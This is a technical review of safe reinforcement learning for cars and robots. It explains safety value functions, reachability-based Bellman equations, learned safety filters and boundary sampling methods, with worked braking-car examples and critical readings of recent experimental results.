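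The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ increases as the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the actions, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. In a state with $n$ viable actions, a safe policy has an entropy of at most $\ln n$, so it can receive a larger bonus in states with a high safety measure.

In a grid world with a cliff, most cells allow four moves, so the bonus can reach 1.39 times $\alpha$. Next to the cliff, only three moves are viable, and the bonus can reach only 1.10 times $\alpha$. At higher temperatures, the most likely path was farther from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal.

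Using $\ln\Lambda(s)$ itself as the bonus would not work as well, because a policy could get a high bonus in states where most of the viable actions lead into a near-trap, as long as it always took the one that didn't. This is harder with the entropy bonus, because the policy has to spread its probability over the actions that count toward the bonus.

The bonus also weakens the guarantee of a failure penalty, since the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the critical ones. For any $\delta>0$, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each critical action below $\delta$. If the penalty is high enough, a policy that always takes the most likely action is completely safe. Higher temperatures require higher penalties.

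The evidence for the effect on robustness is experimental. The researchers trained policies to lean a pendulum towards an angle it couldn't hold, then tested them with random disturbances that were absent from training. When the disturbances reached half of the maximum torque, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16 per cent of runs, and those trained at 0.5 avoided it in almost all runs. The more robust policies kept the pendulum closer to upright and so earned less reward. The trend was similar but much noisier for a simulated one-legged hopper, and some policies trained at high temperatures learned to stand still.

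The same bonus can make a policy less safe when the viable actions are few and the penalty is small. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with actions between −1 and 1. Any negative action leads to a good state, where actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. Any other action leads to a bad state, where every action gives −1. At a temperature of 1, the good state is worth about −0.6 including the bonus, because the policy must keep to a narrow range of actions there. The bad state is worth −0.3, because the policy can act randomly there without losing reward. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with the bonus, learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, an algorithm without it, chose the good state.

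In the exact calculation, raising the penalty for the bad state from 1 to 1.4 would reverse the preference, which agrees with the theorem about penalties. But on a real system, nobody knows in advance how large the penalty must be. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in simulated quadcopters, four-legged robots and wheeled vehicles at high speed. A car near the limit of its tyres' grip is in this position, since only a narrow range of steering and braking keeps it on the road.

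### Capping the reward instead of penalising the crash

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the failure penalty by limiting how much a task's reward can count. Alongside the task value they learn a safety value $Y(s,a)$, based on how close the current policy will come to failure after the action. Without the disturbances that their full version includes, the combined value satisfies

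$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,g(s)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\ Y(s,a)\Big\},$$

where $g(s)$ is a safety margin that is negative in the failure set. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the combined value can hardly exceed the safety value, so even a very large reward can't make a fatal action attractive.

The two values depend on each other, because $Y$ evaluates the policy that $Q$ produces. A small change in $Q$ can switch the policy to a different action and change $Y$ abruptly. Rao and colleagues therefore update $Y$ much faster than $Q$, and prove that the learning converges if the program stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and disturbance. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they report almost no violations on simulated control tasks.

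Their method needs more information than the hovership's program had, since a true-or-false crash signal doesn't provide the margin $g(s)$. They also scale this margin to match the size of the task's rewards, so the designer still has to choose a scale, much like choosing the penalty.

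## Neural value functions for emergency collision avoidance

A safety value function can be learned without a task reward, and a neural network can represent it when the system has too many dimensions for a grid. The network takes a state as input and outputs a single number, and the states with negative outputs form the learned unviable set. Training the network requires an equation that defines the correct output.

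### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Let $l(s)$ be the distance to failure, which is positive before failure and negative after it. For the braking car it is the gap to the obstacle, and the calculation lets the car carry on through the obstacle so that the gap can become negative. The value of a state is the smallest distance on the best possible run from there:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ l(s_t).$$

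Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time, so good moments can offset bad ones. A car that drives for a minute with 40 m of clear road and then hits a lorry would still have a high total. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) write in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that reachability differs from the classical theory of differential games by replacing the running total with a score suited to the task. For obstacle avoidance, the score is the minimum over time, and its sign shows whether the car stayed clear throughout.

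The smallest distance on a run is either the present one or the smallest one from the next state onwards. The action cannot change the present distance, so the best it can do is lead to the next state with the highest value:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V\big(T(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the *safety Bellman equation*. For the braking car, its solution is the gap minus the stopping distance, $V=d-v^2/16$. At 26.5 m and 20 m/s, the value is +1.5 m. One step of full braking takes the car to 24.54 m at 19.2 m/s, where the stopping distance is 23.04 m, so the value is still +1.5 m. One step of coasting instead takes it to 24.5 m at 20 m/s, where the value is −0.5 m. The value therefore becomes negative two seconds before the crash.

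### What discounting repairs and what it breaks

A program that learns by repeated updating can get stuck on a wrong solution of this equation. Suppose the car is parked 10 m short of the obstacle and the network's initial estimate there is −3. The best next state is the same state, so the update gives $\min\{10,-3\}=-3$ and never corrects the error. Any number up to 10 satisfies the equation for the parked car. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true value is the largest of all the solutions, so a wrong value that satisfies the equation exactly can only be too cautious.

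Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted form that has only one solution:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V\big(T(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the parked car's −3 becomes −2.87 after one update and climbs towards 10 with further updates. In general, every starting estimate converges to the same answer, because taking a minimum or a maximum never increases the largest difference between two estimates, and multiplying by $\gamma$ then shrinks it. Such an update is called a *contraction*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also describes a later form of the update with a tighter contraction, which converges faster.

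The unique solution is no longer the true value, though. When the gap only shrinks, as it does for the braking car, the discounted value works out as a weighted average of all the future gaps:

$$V(s_0)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,l(s_t).$$

The car at 24.5 m and 20 m/s ends up half a metre inside the obstacle, but it first passes through many states with large positive gaps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten decisions a second, the discounted average gap is about +1.6 m, so this unviable state gets a positive value. Under this average, every gap from 22.9 m upwards counts as viable at 20 m/s, although a car that brakes fully from 22.9 m hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s.

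*$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that a run continues after each step. Under this interpretation, the value overstates the doomed car's safety because some runs end before the crash, much as they would in a simulation with too short a horizon. The bias is always toward overstating safety because the formula mixes in the present distance, which is never smaller than the minimum distance over the run.

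Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the bias. For the car at 20 m/s, the strip of wrongly accepted gaps is 13 m deep at $\gamma=0.9$, 2.1 m at 0.99 and 0.2 m at 0.999. Keeping $\gamma$ at 0.99 but raising the rate to a hundred decisions a second increases the depth to about 12 m, because the discount applies ten times as often. But learning slows as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because each update removes less of the initial error. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses newer discounted forms designed to contract without changing which states count as safe.

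### Training on the differential equation instead

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains the network on the continuous-time version of the safety equation. For a state whose worst moment lies in the future, this equation requires the value to stay constant under the best action. In the braking example, the value is the gap minus the stopping distance. At speed $v$, the gap shrinks at $v$ metres per second, and full braking at 8 m/s² shortens the stopping distance $v^2/16$ at the same rate, so the value stays constant. If the car coasts at 20 m/s instead, the stopping distance doesn't change, so the value falls by 20 m each second, or 2 m in one 0.1-second step.

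The training program picks random states and times, computes the slopes of the network's output there, and adjusts the weights until the slopes fit the equation. It needs no recorded driving and no discount factor, since it works backwards from the end of a finite horizon, where the value equals $l(s)$. It does need equations for the car's motion, and it ignores crashes beyond the horizon. Even when the average error in the equation is small, the value can have the wrong sign in a particular state.

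### Steering round an obstacle on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the discounted equation to a car that meets a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Stopping from 15 m/s takes at least 38 m on this surface, compared with 14 m for the braking car in the earlier example. The driver may have to steer round the obstacle, and steering too hard can spin the car.

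The vehicle model merges the two wheels of each axle into one and tracks the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A tyre's sideways force grows with the angle between the tyre and its direction of travel until the tyre slides, and then stays constant. Braking and steering share the available grip. A tyre that uses 80 per cent of its grip for braking has 60 per cent left for steering, because the two forces are at right angles and their combined size is limited.

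The failure set contains both collisions and loss of stability. To measure the distance to a collision, the researchers treat the car and the obstacle as 5 m by 3 m rectangles and find the direction in which the gap between them is widest. To measure stability, they check whether a small disturbance to the car's sideslip and rate of turn would die out. They rescale both margins and combine them into a smooth function that always lies slightly below the smaller one, which makes the combined margin slightly conservative. Because instability itself counts as a failure, the learned unviable set may include states from which an expert could recover from the skid and avoid the obstacle.

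The value network has six inputs: the three speeds just mentioned, the obstacle's relative position in two directions, and its relative heading. It has three hidden layers of 256 units and about 130,000 weights, compared with 15.6 billion entries for the six-dimensional grid described earlier. To collect training data, five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a real car, a Changan Deepal SL03, at various speeds and distances. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million transitions, with collisions in roughly 35 per cent of the trajectories.

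Like the critic for dead ends, a network trained only on recordings may overrate actions that no driver tried, so taking the maximum value over all actions is unsafe. Jiang and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the value of each state-action pair, and pull the state's value towards the values of the better actions in the data. When the estimated value of a recorded action is safer than that of the state, they weight the error by 0.8, and otherwise by 0.2.

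For the braking car at 26.5 m, this rule gives a value between those of the recorded actions. If half the drivers braked fully (+1.5 m) and half coasted (−0.5 m), the state's value would be 1.1 m instead of 1.5 m. If only one driver in twenty braked, it would be about −0.15 m, and the network would label a viable state unviable. The learned set therefore depends on how the drivers drove. The rule's error is in the opposite direction to the discount's, but the two need not cancel.

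The researchers show that a maximum error of $\varepsilon$ in each update can grow to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the final value, which is $100\varepsilon$ for the $\gamma=0.99$ they used. Their value equation assumes the worst possible disturbance, but the training target uses only the next state that the car actually reached. The learned values therefore reflect the bumps and patches of ice that occurred during the recordings, not the worst ones possible.

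The learned boundary looks plausible. The unviable region extends further in front of the obstacle as speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, and it becomes lopsided when the car is at an angle. However, the boundary was not compared with an exact solution, so these shapes are only weak evidence of where it should lie.

### What the learned value added

Jiang and colleagues used the value to train a steering policy, not to check the policy's actions while driving. In their simulation, a separate controller holds the car's speed, and the policy chooses only the steering angle. The penalty at each step is zero while the car is inside the learned safe set and up to 1 when it is outside. The learning algorithm, a version of soft actor-critic, keeps the expected discounted sum of penalties below 1 by adjusting a multiplier on the penalty. This limits only the average, so the car may still leave the safe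 set at times.

The obstacle was 40 m down the road, and the car had to pass it, return to its lane and reach a target at 80 m. Each of the two baselines changed one component of the method. One used the current safety margin as the cost instead of the learned value, and the other kept the learned value but adjusted the multiplier by a simpler rule. All three methods also penalized collisions and leaving the road. The table gives averages over ten random seeds, with the paper's signs reversed so that positive values mean safe.

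| Cost and multiplier rule | No collision | Reached the target | Smallest learned value | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value, full rule | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Present margin, full rule | 100% | 70% | 0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Learned value, simpler rule | 100% | 90% | 0.017 | 0.115 rad |

None of the cars hit the obstacle, so the experiment gives no evidence that looking ahead prevented collisions. The success rates differed because some cars left the road or turned too far from their heading, which also counted as failure. If there was one run per seed, the gap between 70 and 100 per cent is only three runs and could be due to chance. The comparison of smallest values is also somewhat circular, because two of the policies were trained on the same value function that was used to evaluate them.

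The researchers then put the first policy in the real car and drove at the obstacle at about 15 m/s on a test surface with similar friction. They switched off the car's electronic stability control. For comparison, they also tested a conventional system that plans a collision-free path and follows it with a predictive controller. Both systems avoided the obstacle. The learned policy kept slightly more clearance (1.15 m against 1.04 m) and disturbed the car much less. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s against 1.24 m/s, its peak rate of turn was 15.5 degrees per second against 32.1, and its largest steering angle was 5 degrees against 11.

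These figures describe a single comparison, and Jiang and colleagues don't say how often they repeated it or report computing times. The test does show that a policy trained with a learned value function can steer a full-size car through a swerve on a slippery surface. Few of the methods so far have been tested in anything close to these conditions. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles and patchy friction to future work.

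### Reading the value or simulating the fallback

Once the car is driving, a safety filter can use the learned value directly. A *value-based* filter checks the network's output for the proposed action and hands control to the fallback policy if the output is negative. A *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car reaches, within a fixed time, a state known to be safe, such as standing still clear of obstacles.

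The two filters can give different results for the braking car at 26.5 m. Even a perfectly trained value network with $\gamma=0.99$ assigns a value of +1.6 m to the state after one step of coasting, so a filter that uses this value lets the car coast. A rollout filter simulates the coasting step followed by full braking, predicts contact about two seconds later, and rejects the action. As with rollout labels, a poor fallback policy makes the rollout filter too cautious but not unsafe, as long as the simulator is accurate.

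*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two filters on a small simulated robot with two driven wheels. In one task the robot had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a square wall, and in the other it had to circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. Both filters used the same kind of learned value and fallback policy. They monitored an agent as it learned, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second, with five random seeds each.

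The rollout filter allowed no violations. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two baselines without a filter, one that ended the run after each violation and one that limited the average cost. Because the two filters differed mainly in how they checked an action, the result suggests that the fallback policy was good enough to keep the robot safe and that errors in the value network let the unsafe actions through. However, the rollout filter used a simulator that exactly matched the robot's world, which a road car would not have.

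Agents trained with either safety filter eventually achieved returns at least as high as the baselines. On the circling task, agents with the rollout filter learned fastest and achieved the highest return. Oh and colleagues think this is because the task rewards driving fast near the wall, and the filter prevented the many crashes that would otherwise have ended runs there.

They also prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. Such a filter changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the viability kernel. It leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available, and it makes any other policy safe. An agent that learns the best policy with the filter in place therefore performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place after training. A filter that rejects some viable actions, as a rollout filter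 with a learned fallback may, could still exclude the best policy.

### Judging an action without predicting its result

A value function of the state alone can't judge an action until something predicts where the action leads. On a real car that means running a model of the dynamics during the drive, and an error in the model adds to any error in the value. He and colleagues avoid the prediction by learning a *state-action barrier function* $B(s,a)$, which takes the action as an input. They require a set of states $S$ that meets three conditions (with their signs reversed, so that positive means safe):

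1. No state in $S$ has failed.
2. Every state in $S$ has at least one action with $B(s,a)\ge 0$.
3. Every such action leads to another state in $S$.

These are the properties that make the viable set $Q_V$ sufficient for safety, written as conditions on a function. The exact safety value provides one such function:

$$B(s,a)=\min\big\{l(s),\ V(T(s,a))\big\}.$$

For the braking car at 26.5 m, $B$ equals −0.5 for coasting and 1.5 for full braking. The formula and the training data both include the next state, but once a network has learned $B$, the filter can evaluate the network without computing the next state. As in Kalisiak's system, the filter then picks the accepted action closest to the proposed one.

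He and colleagues offer two main ways to train the network. One uses reinforcement learning on the safety Bellman equation and aims for the largest possible safe set. The other runs an expert controller, such as emergency braking, from many initial states. Runs that reach a known safe state without a violation become the training examples, and the network must accept the expert's actions on them. This method learns a smaller set because it includes only states that the expert can handle.

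The expert method has a guarantee for imperfect networks. Suppose the learned function violates its training conditions by at most $\varepsilon$, and the expert's action must preserve at least a fraction $\beta$ of the safety margin at each step. The designer shrinks the permitted region by $2\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ and loosens the filter's threshold by $(1+\beta)\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$. Without the looser threshold, the filter might reject every action in some state. The smaller region compensates for the looser threshold. In the vehicle example, $\varepsilon$ was 0.083 on the training samples and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the region had to shrink by 0.18. The example used 0.2.

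The necessary margin grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1. The reinforcement-learning method corresponds to $\beta=1$, so it has no such guarantee, but the researchers chose it for their main comparison because its set was larger. They simulated a small vehicle among four round obstacles from 141 starting states and counted how many runs had no violations. The filter they compared it with used a learned model of the dynamics and a learned barrier function of the state.

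| Controller | No filter | Filter with a learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field that ignores obstacles | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Potential field that avoids obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Learned policy without a penalty | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Learned policy with a penalty | 82% | 89% | 100% |

The state-action filter was clearly safer, probably because it had one source of error instead of two. Both filters took between 1.5 and 2.6 ms per decision, so it had no speed advantage. A predictive controller that planned 20 steps ahead also avoided every violation but took 33 ms. Five of the 141 runs with the unpenalised learned policy ended in a violation, although every run started inside the learned safe set.

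The learned boundaries hardly changed when He and colleagues switched between the discounted and undiscounted equations, but this is reassuring only for vehicles like theirs. Their vehicle moves at no more than one unit of distance per second and can stop in 0.2 s, or four decisions, so the discount has little time to distort the average. The distortion would be much larger for a car that needs 25 decisions to stop. Collecting the training data involves violating the constraints, so the researchers recommend doing it in a simulator.

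### Training against an adversarial disturbance

Recorded driving contains only the disturbances that occurred, but a simulator can search for worse ones. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a second policy to choose disturbances $d$ that make the controller fail. Their value function satisfies the safety Bellman equation with $\max_a\min_d V(T(s,a,d))$ in place of $\max_a V(T(s,a))$, the same worst-case rule that Weekly and Bayen's solver applies on a grid.

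The disturbance policy receives the controller's action before responding, which makes it a stronger opponent. It also learns faster than the controller, so that it stays close to the best response as the controller changes. Training uses a discounted version of the equation.

A disturbance policy trained against one controller may miss the weaknesses of another, and a safety filter can produce actions that the original controller would never have chosen. The researchers therefore train the disturbance policy further against controllers saved at many stages of several training runs. While the robot moves, the filter uses this policy to find the most harmful response to each candidate action instead of searching through all possible disturbances.

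Their filter also intervenes earlier than one that switches to the fallback policy at the last moment. It picks the action closest to the proposed one that still preserves a chosen fraction of the current safety value under the predicted disturbance. For the braking car at 26.5 m, without disturbances, a filter that only keeps the value positive allows braking at about 2 m/s², while one that must preserve half of the 1.5 m safety value requires about 5 m/s². Unlike switching at the last moment, braking earlier leaves room for errors in the learned value.

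In a simulation of a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, a force of up to 50 N could push the robot's body at any point and in any direction. The robot failed if a corner of its body came within 10 cm of the ground. In 50 trials per method, it stayed safe in 16 per cent of trials without a filter, 38 per cent with a last-moment switching filter, and 100 per cent with the new filter. The switching filter also made the robot jerk back and forth between its two policies, so the robot made little progress.

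Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The trials also used the same disturbance policy that the new filter uses to evaluate actions, so the filter could predict the disturbances. The researchers' guarantee for the learned version covers only disturbance policies close to that one. A sideways gust or an icy patch outside the range of the training disturbances could still push the robot, or a car, into an unviable state.

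## Choosing simulator data near the point of no return

A neural value function needs to be most accurate where its output is close to zero, because a safety filter intervenes based on the sign of that output. Its accuracy depends largely on which states the training program samples, but most ways of collecting driving data yield few states with values near zero.

### What ordinary driving leaves out

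Suppose a careful driver approaches the stopped obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes at a steady 3 m/s², aiming to stop 2 m short. At speed $v$ the gap is then $2+v^2/6$ metres, while the boundary between viable and unviable states lies at $v^2/16$. The car has 44 m to spare at 20 m/s and 12 m at 10 m/s, and it never gets closer than 2 m to the boundary. A classifier trained on a thousand such approaches could put the boundary at almost any gap smaller than the driver's at each speed and still fit the data.

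Random driving fills the log with similar crashes, because a car that steers at random on a narrow road leaves it within seconds, usually before it has entered a bend at high speed. In the racing tests by Evans and colleagues, the random driver stayed on the track only because the supervisor kept correcting it.

A log also leaves out every action the driver didn't take. Recording more traffic helps only slowly. In *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021) point out that even large amounts of real data are not guaranteed to include every relevant scene.

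A simulator can start the car in any state and try several actions from it, so the remaining difficulty is choosing the starting states. If the program draws gaps at random from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, only about 2 per cent of the starting states lie within a metre of the boundary. Even a rough guess at the boundary would label most of the others correctly, so simulating them does little to improve the classifier.

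Favrin and colleagues at BMW chose starting states to test an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. A learning agent proposes the starting speed, the gap and the movements of the lead vehicle, and is rewarded more for worse violations of the controller's specification. Without limits, the agent can start the car where a crash is already unavoidable, which reveals nothing about the controller. Favrin and colleagues check each proposal with a simple model in which both vehicles brake as hard as they can. If the rear car couldn't stop in time, the program moves the proposal to the nearest state on the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes. For a rear car at 20 m/s and a lead vehicle at 15 m/s, both braking at 8 m/s², the smallest permitted gap would be about 11 m. They report that this restriction made the agent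 learn significantly better. However, a program that has to learn the boundary itself needs states on both sides of it.

### Trajectories that barely stay safe

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) calculate where the boundary should be and sample there. Their method starts from trajectories that touch the edge of the failure set without crossing it. A car on such a trajectory would have failed if it had started slightly faster or slightly closer.

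Pontryagin's maximum principle is a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. It gives each state variable a weight at each moment, and these weights together form the *costate* $p$. Here each weight shows how a small change in its variable now would affect the safety margin at the moment of touching, if the controls stayed the same. The best action at any moment is the one that improves the margin most according to these weights.

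Write $h(x)$ for the safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the failure set, and $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ for the motion of the system under the control $u$. A trajectory that barely stays safe and touches the edge at time $T$ must satisfy

$$\dot p=-\big(\nabla f(x)+\nabla g(x)\,u\big)^{\!\top}p,\qquad u=\arg\max_{v}\ p^{\top}g(x)\,v,$$

$$h(x_T)=0,\qquad p_T=\nabla h(x_T),\qquad p_T^{\top}\dot x_T=0.$$

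The first line gives the rules for how the weights change over time and for choosing the control. The second line describes the moment of touching, when the margin is zero, the weights equal the slope of the margin, and the margin has stopped shrinking. If the margin were still shrinking, the system would be in the failure set an instant later.

For the braking car, the margin is the gap $d$. Requiring that the gap has stopped shrinking means that the car touches the obstacle at zero speed. At that moment, the gap has a weight of 1 and the speed has a weight of 0. At a time $\tau$ before touching, the gap still has a weight of 1, because an extra metre now is an extra metre at the end. The speed has a weight of $-\tau$, because an extra 1 m/s for $\tau$ seconds uses up $\tau$ metres. Extra speed at any point in the approach therefore reduces the final gap, so full braking is always the best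 control.

Running the motion backwards from the point of contact gives a speed of $8\tau$ and a gap of $4\tau^2$ at $\tau$ seconds before contact. The car was 4 m away at 8 m/s one second before contact, 16 m away at 16 m/s two seconds before, and 25 m away at 20 m/s two and a half seconds before. These states all satisfy $d=v^2/16$, the boundary found earlier. This single calculation gives the whole boundary curve without a grid, a rollout or a search over braking sequences.

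Dallas and colleagues derive the conditions from the problem of reaching the edge of the permitted set as quickly as possible. Ordinary solutions to that problem hit the edge at an angle and cross it. They prove that trajectories able to touch the edge and remain inside belong to an exceptional class, called *abnormal*, for which the time taken does not appear in the conditions. The proof assumes that the control changes smoothly when the trajectory touches the edge. A system that can change its velocity instantly could head straight for the edge and stop there, so the conditions would not describe its boundary. They suggest that plain sampling around the edge may work well for such a system.

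A race car has many possible touching points, so the program finds them in three steps:

1. It draws random states from the permitted set.
2. From each one, it uses gradient descent to find a nearby touching point that satisfies the three conditions at time $T$.
3. It integrates the motion and the weights backwards in time from that point, with the control given by a formula.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so some of these trajectories may not lie on the boundary. For example, a trajectory that brakes straight towards the obstacle can satisfy them even when the lane beside it is free and a car 25 m away could swerve. A misplaced trajectory wastes samples but does little other harm, because Dallas and colleagues train the value function with DeepReach, which checks the safety equation at each sampled state and needs no labels.

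### What the boundary samples added

The test track is an oval with 20 m straights and bends of 12 m radius, and the car fails if it strays more than 3 m from the centre line. The vehicle model has eight state variables: progress along the track, sideways position, direction, speed, rate of turn, sideslip, steering angle and wheel torque. The controller sets how fast the steering angle and torque change, so the car responds more slowly than one whose steering angle can change instantly.

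In each of the new method's training sets, 40 per cent of the samples came from inside the permitted set and 60 per cent from the boundary trajectories, shifted sideways at random by up to 10 cm so that they fell on both sides. The baseline replaced the 60 per cent with uniform boundary samples, apparently drawn around the edge of the track. If so, its extra samples lay where a violation was about to happen, while the new method's lay where a violation became unavoidable. Neither method sampled all states uniformly, as DeepReach usually does, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new method gains over that approach.

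The researchers could not compute an exact solution in eight dimensions, so they trained a larger network for 300,000 passes through the data and used its safe set as a reference. The table gives the overlap between each learned safe set and the reference set, measured as the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union, so 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Network layers | Training passes | Boundary trajectories | Baseline |
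|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Sampling near the boundary clearly speeds up learning, especially for the smaller network. For the larger network, the advantage is almost gone by 70,000 passes. More data did not help the baseline catch up as more passes did. With 60,000 samples and 50,000 passes, the smaller networks scored 0.73 and 0.51. Dallas and colleagues plot one pair of learned sets, in which the baseline's set is too large, so at least some of its errors are false-safe.

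Failure rates followed the same pattern. After 30,000 passes, the new samples cut the rate from 66 to 30 per cent for the smaller network, but only from 50 to 45 per cent for the larger one. With longer training, the gap between the two methods narrowed and the rate fell to as little as 8 per cent. A longer prediction horizon made the problem harder. For the larger network after 70,000 passes, the new samples cut the rate from 35 to 16 per cent with a horizon of 4.5 s, and from 47 to 36 per cent with one of 6 s. The paper does not define a failed run, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how safe either one is. Each comparison used four training runs per method.

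The researchers then put a trained filter in a drive-by-wire car with a motor at each wheel, and a human driver tried to race it round the oval. The filter changes the driver's commands as little as possible while preventing the safety value from falling by more than about 10 per cent a second. It altered the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and cut the torque sharply before the bends, so the car slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s as it entered the bends. The car stayed on the track throughout. In one bend, the driver steered too little, and in a simulation that used the driver's commands unchanged, the car went off the outer edge. Each correction took about 3 ms to compute.

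That run shows the value function is fast and accurate enough to be useful on a real car. Dallas and colleagues report no laps with a filter trained on the baseline data, so we can't tell from this run how much the choice of samples contributed.

### Finding the highest viable speed

Optimisation can also find boundary states one at a time, and then each comes with proof that it is viable. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, do this for robot arms, whose state consists of the angle and speed of each joint. An arm fails if a joint exceeds its angle or speed limit. For a chosen set of angles $q^{\text{init}}$ and a direction of movement $\mathbf{d}$, a solver looks for the fastest start from which the arm can still come to rest:

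$$\max\ \lVert\dot q_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_0=q^{\text{init}},\quad \dot q_0=\lVert\dot q_0\rVert\,\mathbf{d},\quad x_N=x_{N-1},$$

with the equations of motion and all the limits satisfied at every step. The last condition requires the arm to be at rest at the end, so the solution is itself a run that proves the start is viable. The start must also lie on the boundary, because otherwise the solver could raise the speed a little further. For the braking car at a gap of 25 m, the same calculation would return 20 m/s. The argument needs only a local optimum, but also a horizon long enough for the arm to stop, so the program keeps lengthening the horizon until the speed no longer rises.

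The network then learns the highest viable speed for each position and direction, so it needs no unviable examples. This is an important advantage because the usual alternative labels a fixed starting state unviable when the solver finds no solution, and La Rocca and colleagues note that the solver may have missed one.

A single highest speed describes the viable set completely only if every lower speed in the same direction is also viable. This is true of a robot arm whose motors are strong enough to hold it still in any position, because the arm can make the same movement more slowly. It is also true of the braking car. The proof for the arm doesn't cover cars in general, because it requires a motor for every direction of movement and a car has none that pushes it sideways.

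La Rocca and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums with one, two and three links. They compared it with active learning, which labels fixed states chosen near the current estimate of the boundary, and with a Hamilton-Jacobi method that works backwards in time and retrains a network at every step. The table gives the typical error in the highest viable speed, in radians per second, for joints with a top speed of 10.

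| System | State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Hamilton-Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Two links | 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Three links | 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

With three links, VBOC took less than half an hour to match the accuracy that active learning reached in six hours. But its error was twice as high on new states as on the training states, so it had not sampled the boundary densely enough. The boundary has only one dimension fewer than the full state space, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The error measure also treats overestimated and underestimated speeds alike, although an overestimate can make an unsafe state look safe. A filter based on the network would need a safety margin. La Rocca and colleagues leave obstacles, and guarantees for the learned set, to future work.

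### Letting the classifier choose the next run

Active learning is slower in that comparison, but it needs less from the simulator, which only has to label a given state. Active learning generalises repeated halving. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the program could simulate a gap of 50 m, find it viable, try 25 m or slightly less, and keep halving the remaining interval. Ten runs would narrow a 100 m range to about 10 cm, whereas an evenly spaced search at that resolution would take a thousand.

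*Computing controllable sets for safe and stable automated vehicles* (Shojaei and Palle, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, applies active learning to adaptive cruise control. The labels come from a predictive controller that plans the car's acceleration over the next 5 s in steps of 0.1 s. The controller is penalized for coming within 5 m of the vehicle ahead, and the penalty is so large that it does so only when no plan can keep that distance. Any violation larger than a numerical tolerance marks the starting state as infeasible. The planning problem is a quadratic program, which solvers handle reliably, so a missed solution is less of a concern here than for a robot arm. Each label covers only 5 s because the controller has no condition on its final state.

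A support vector machine learns from the first labels and estimates the probability $p$ that a new state is feasible. Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$. The program next simulates states with high entropy, favouring those near the calculated stopping distance and far from earlier samples. Without that last preference, it would keep picking almost identical states. Large violations also get more weight in training, which pulls the classifier's attention towards the states where a mistake would cost most.

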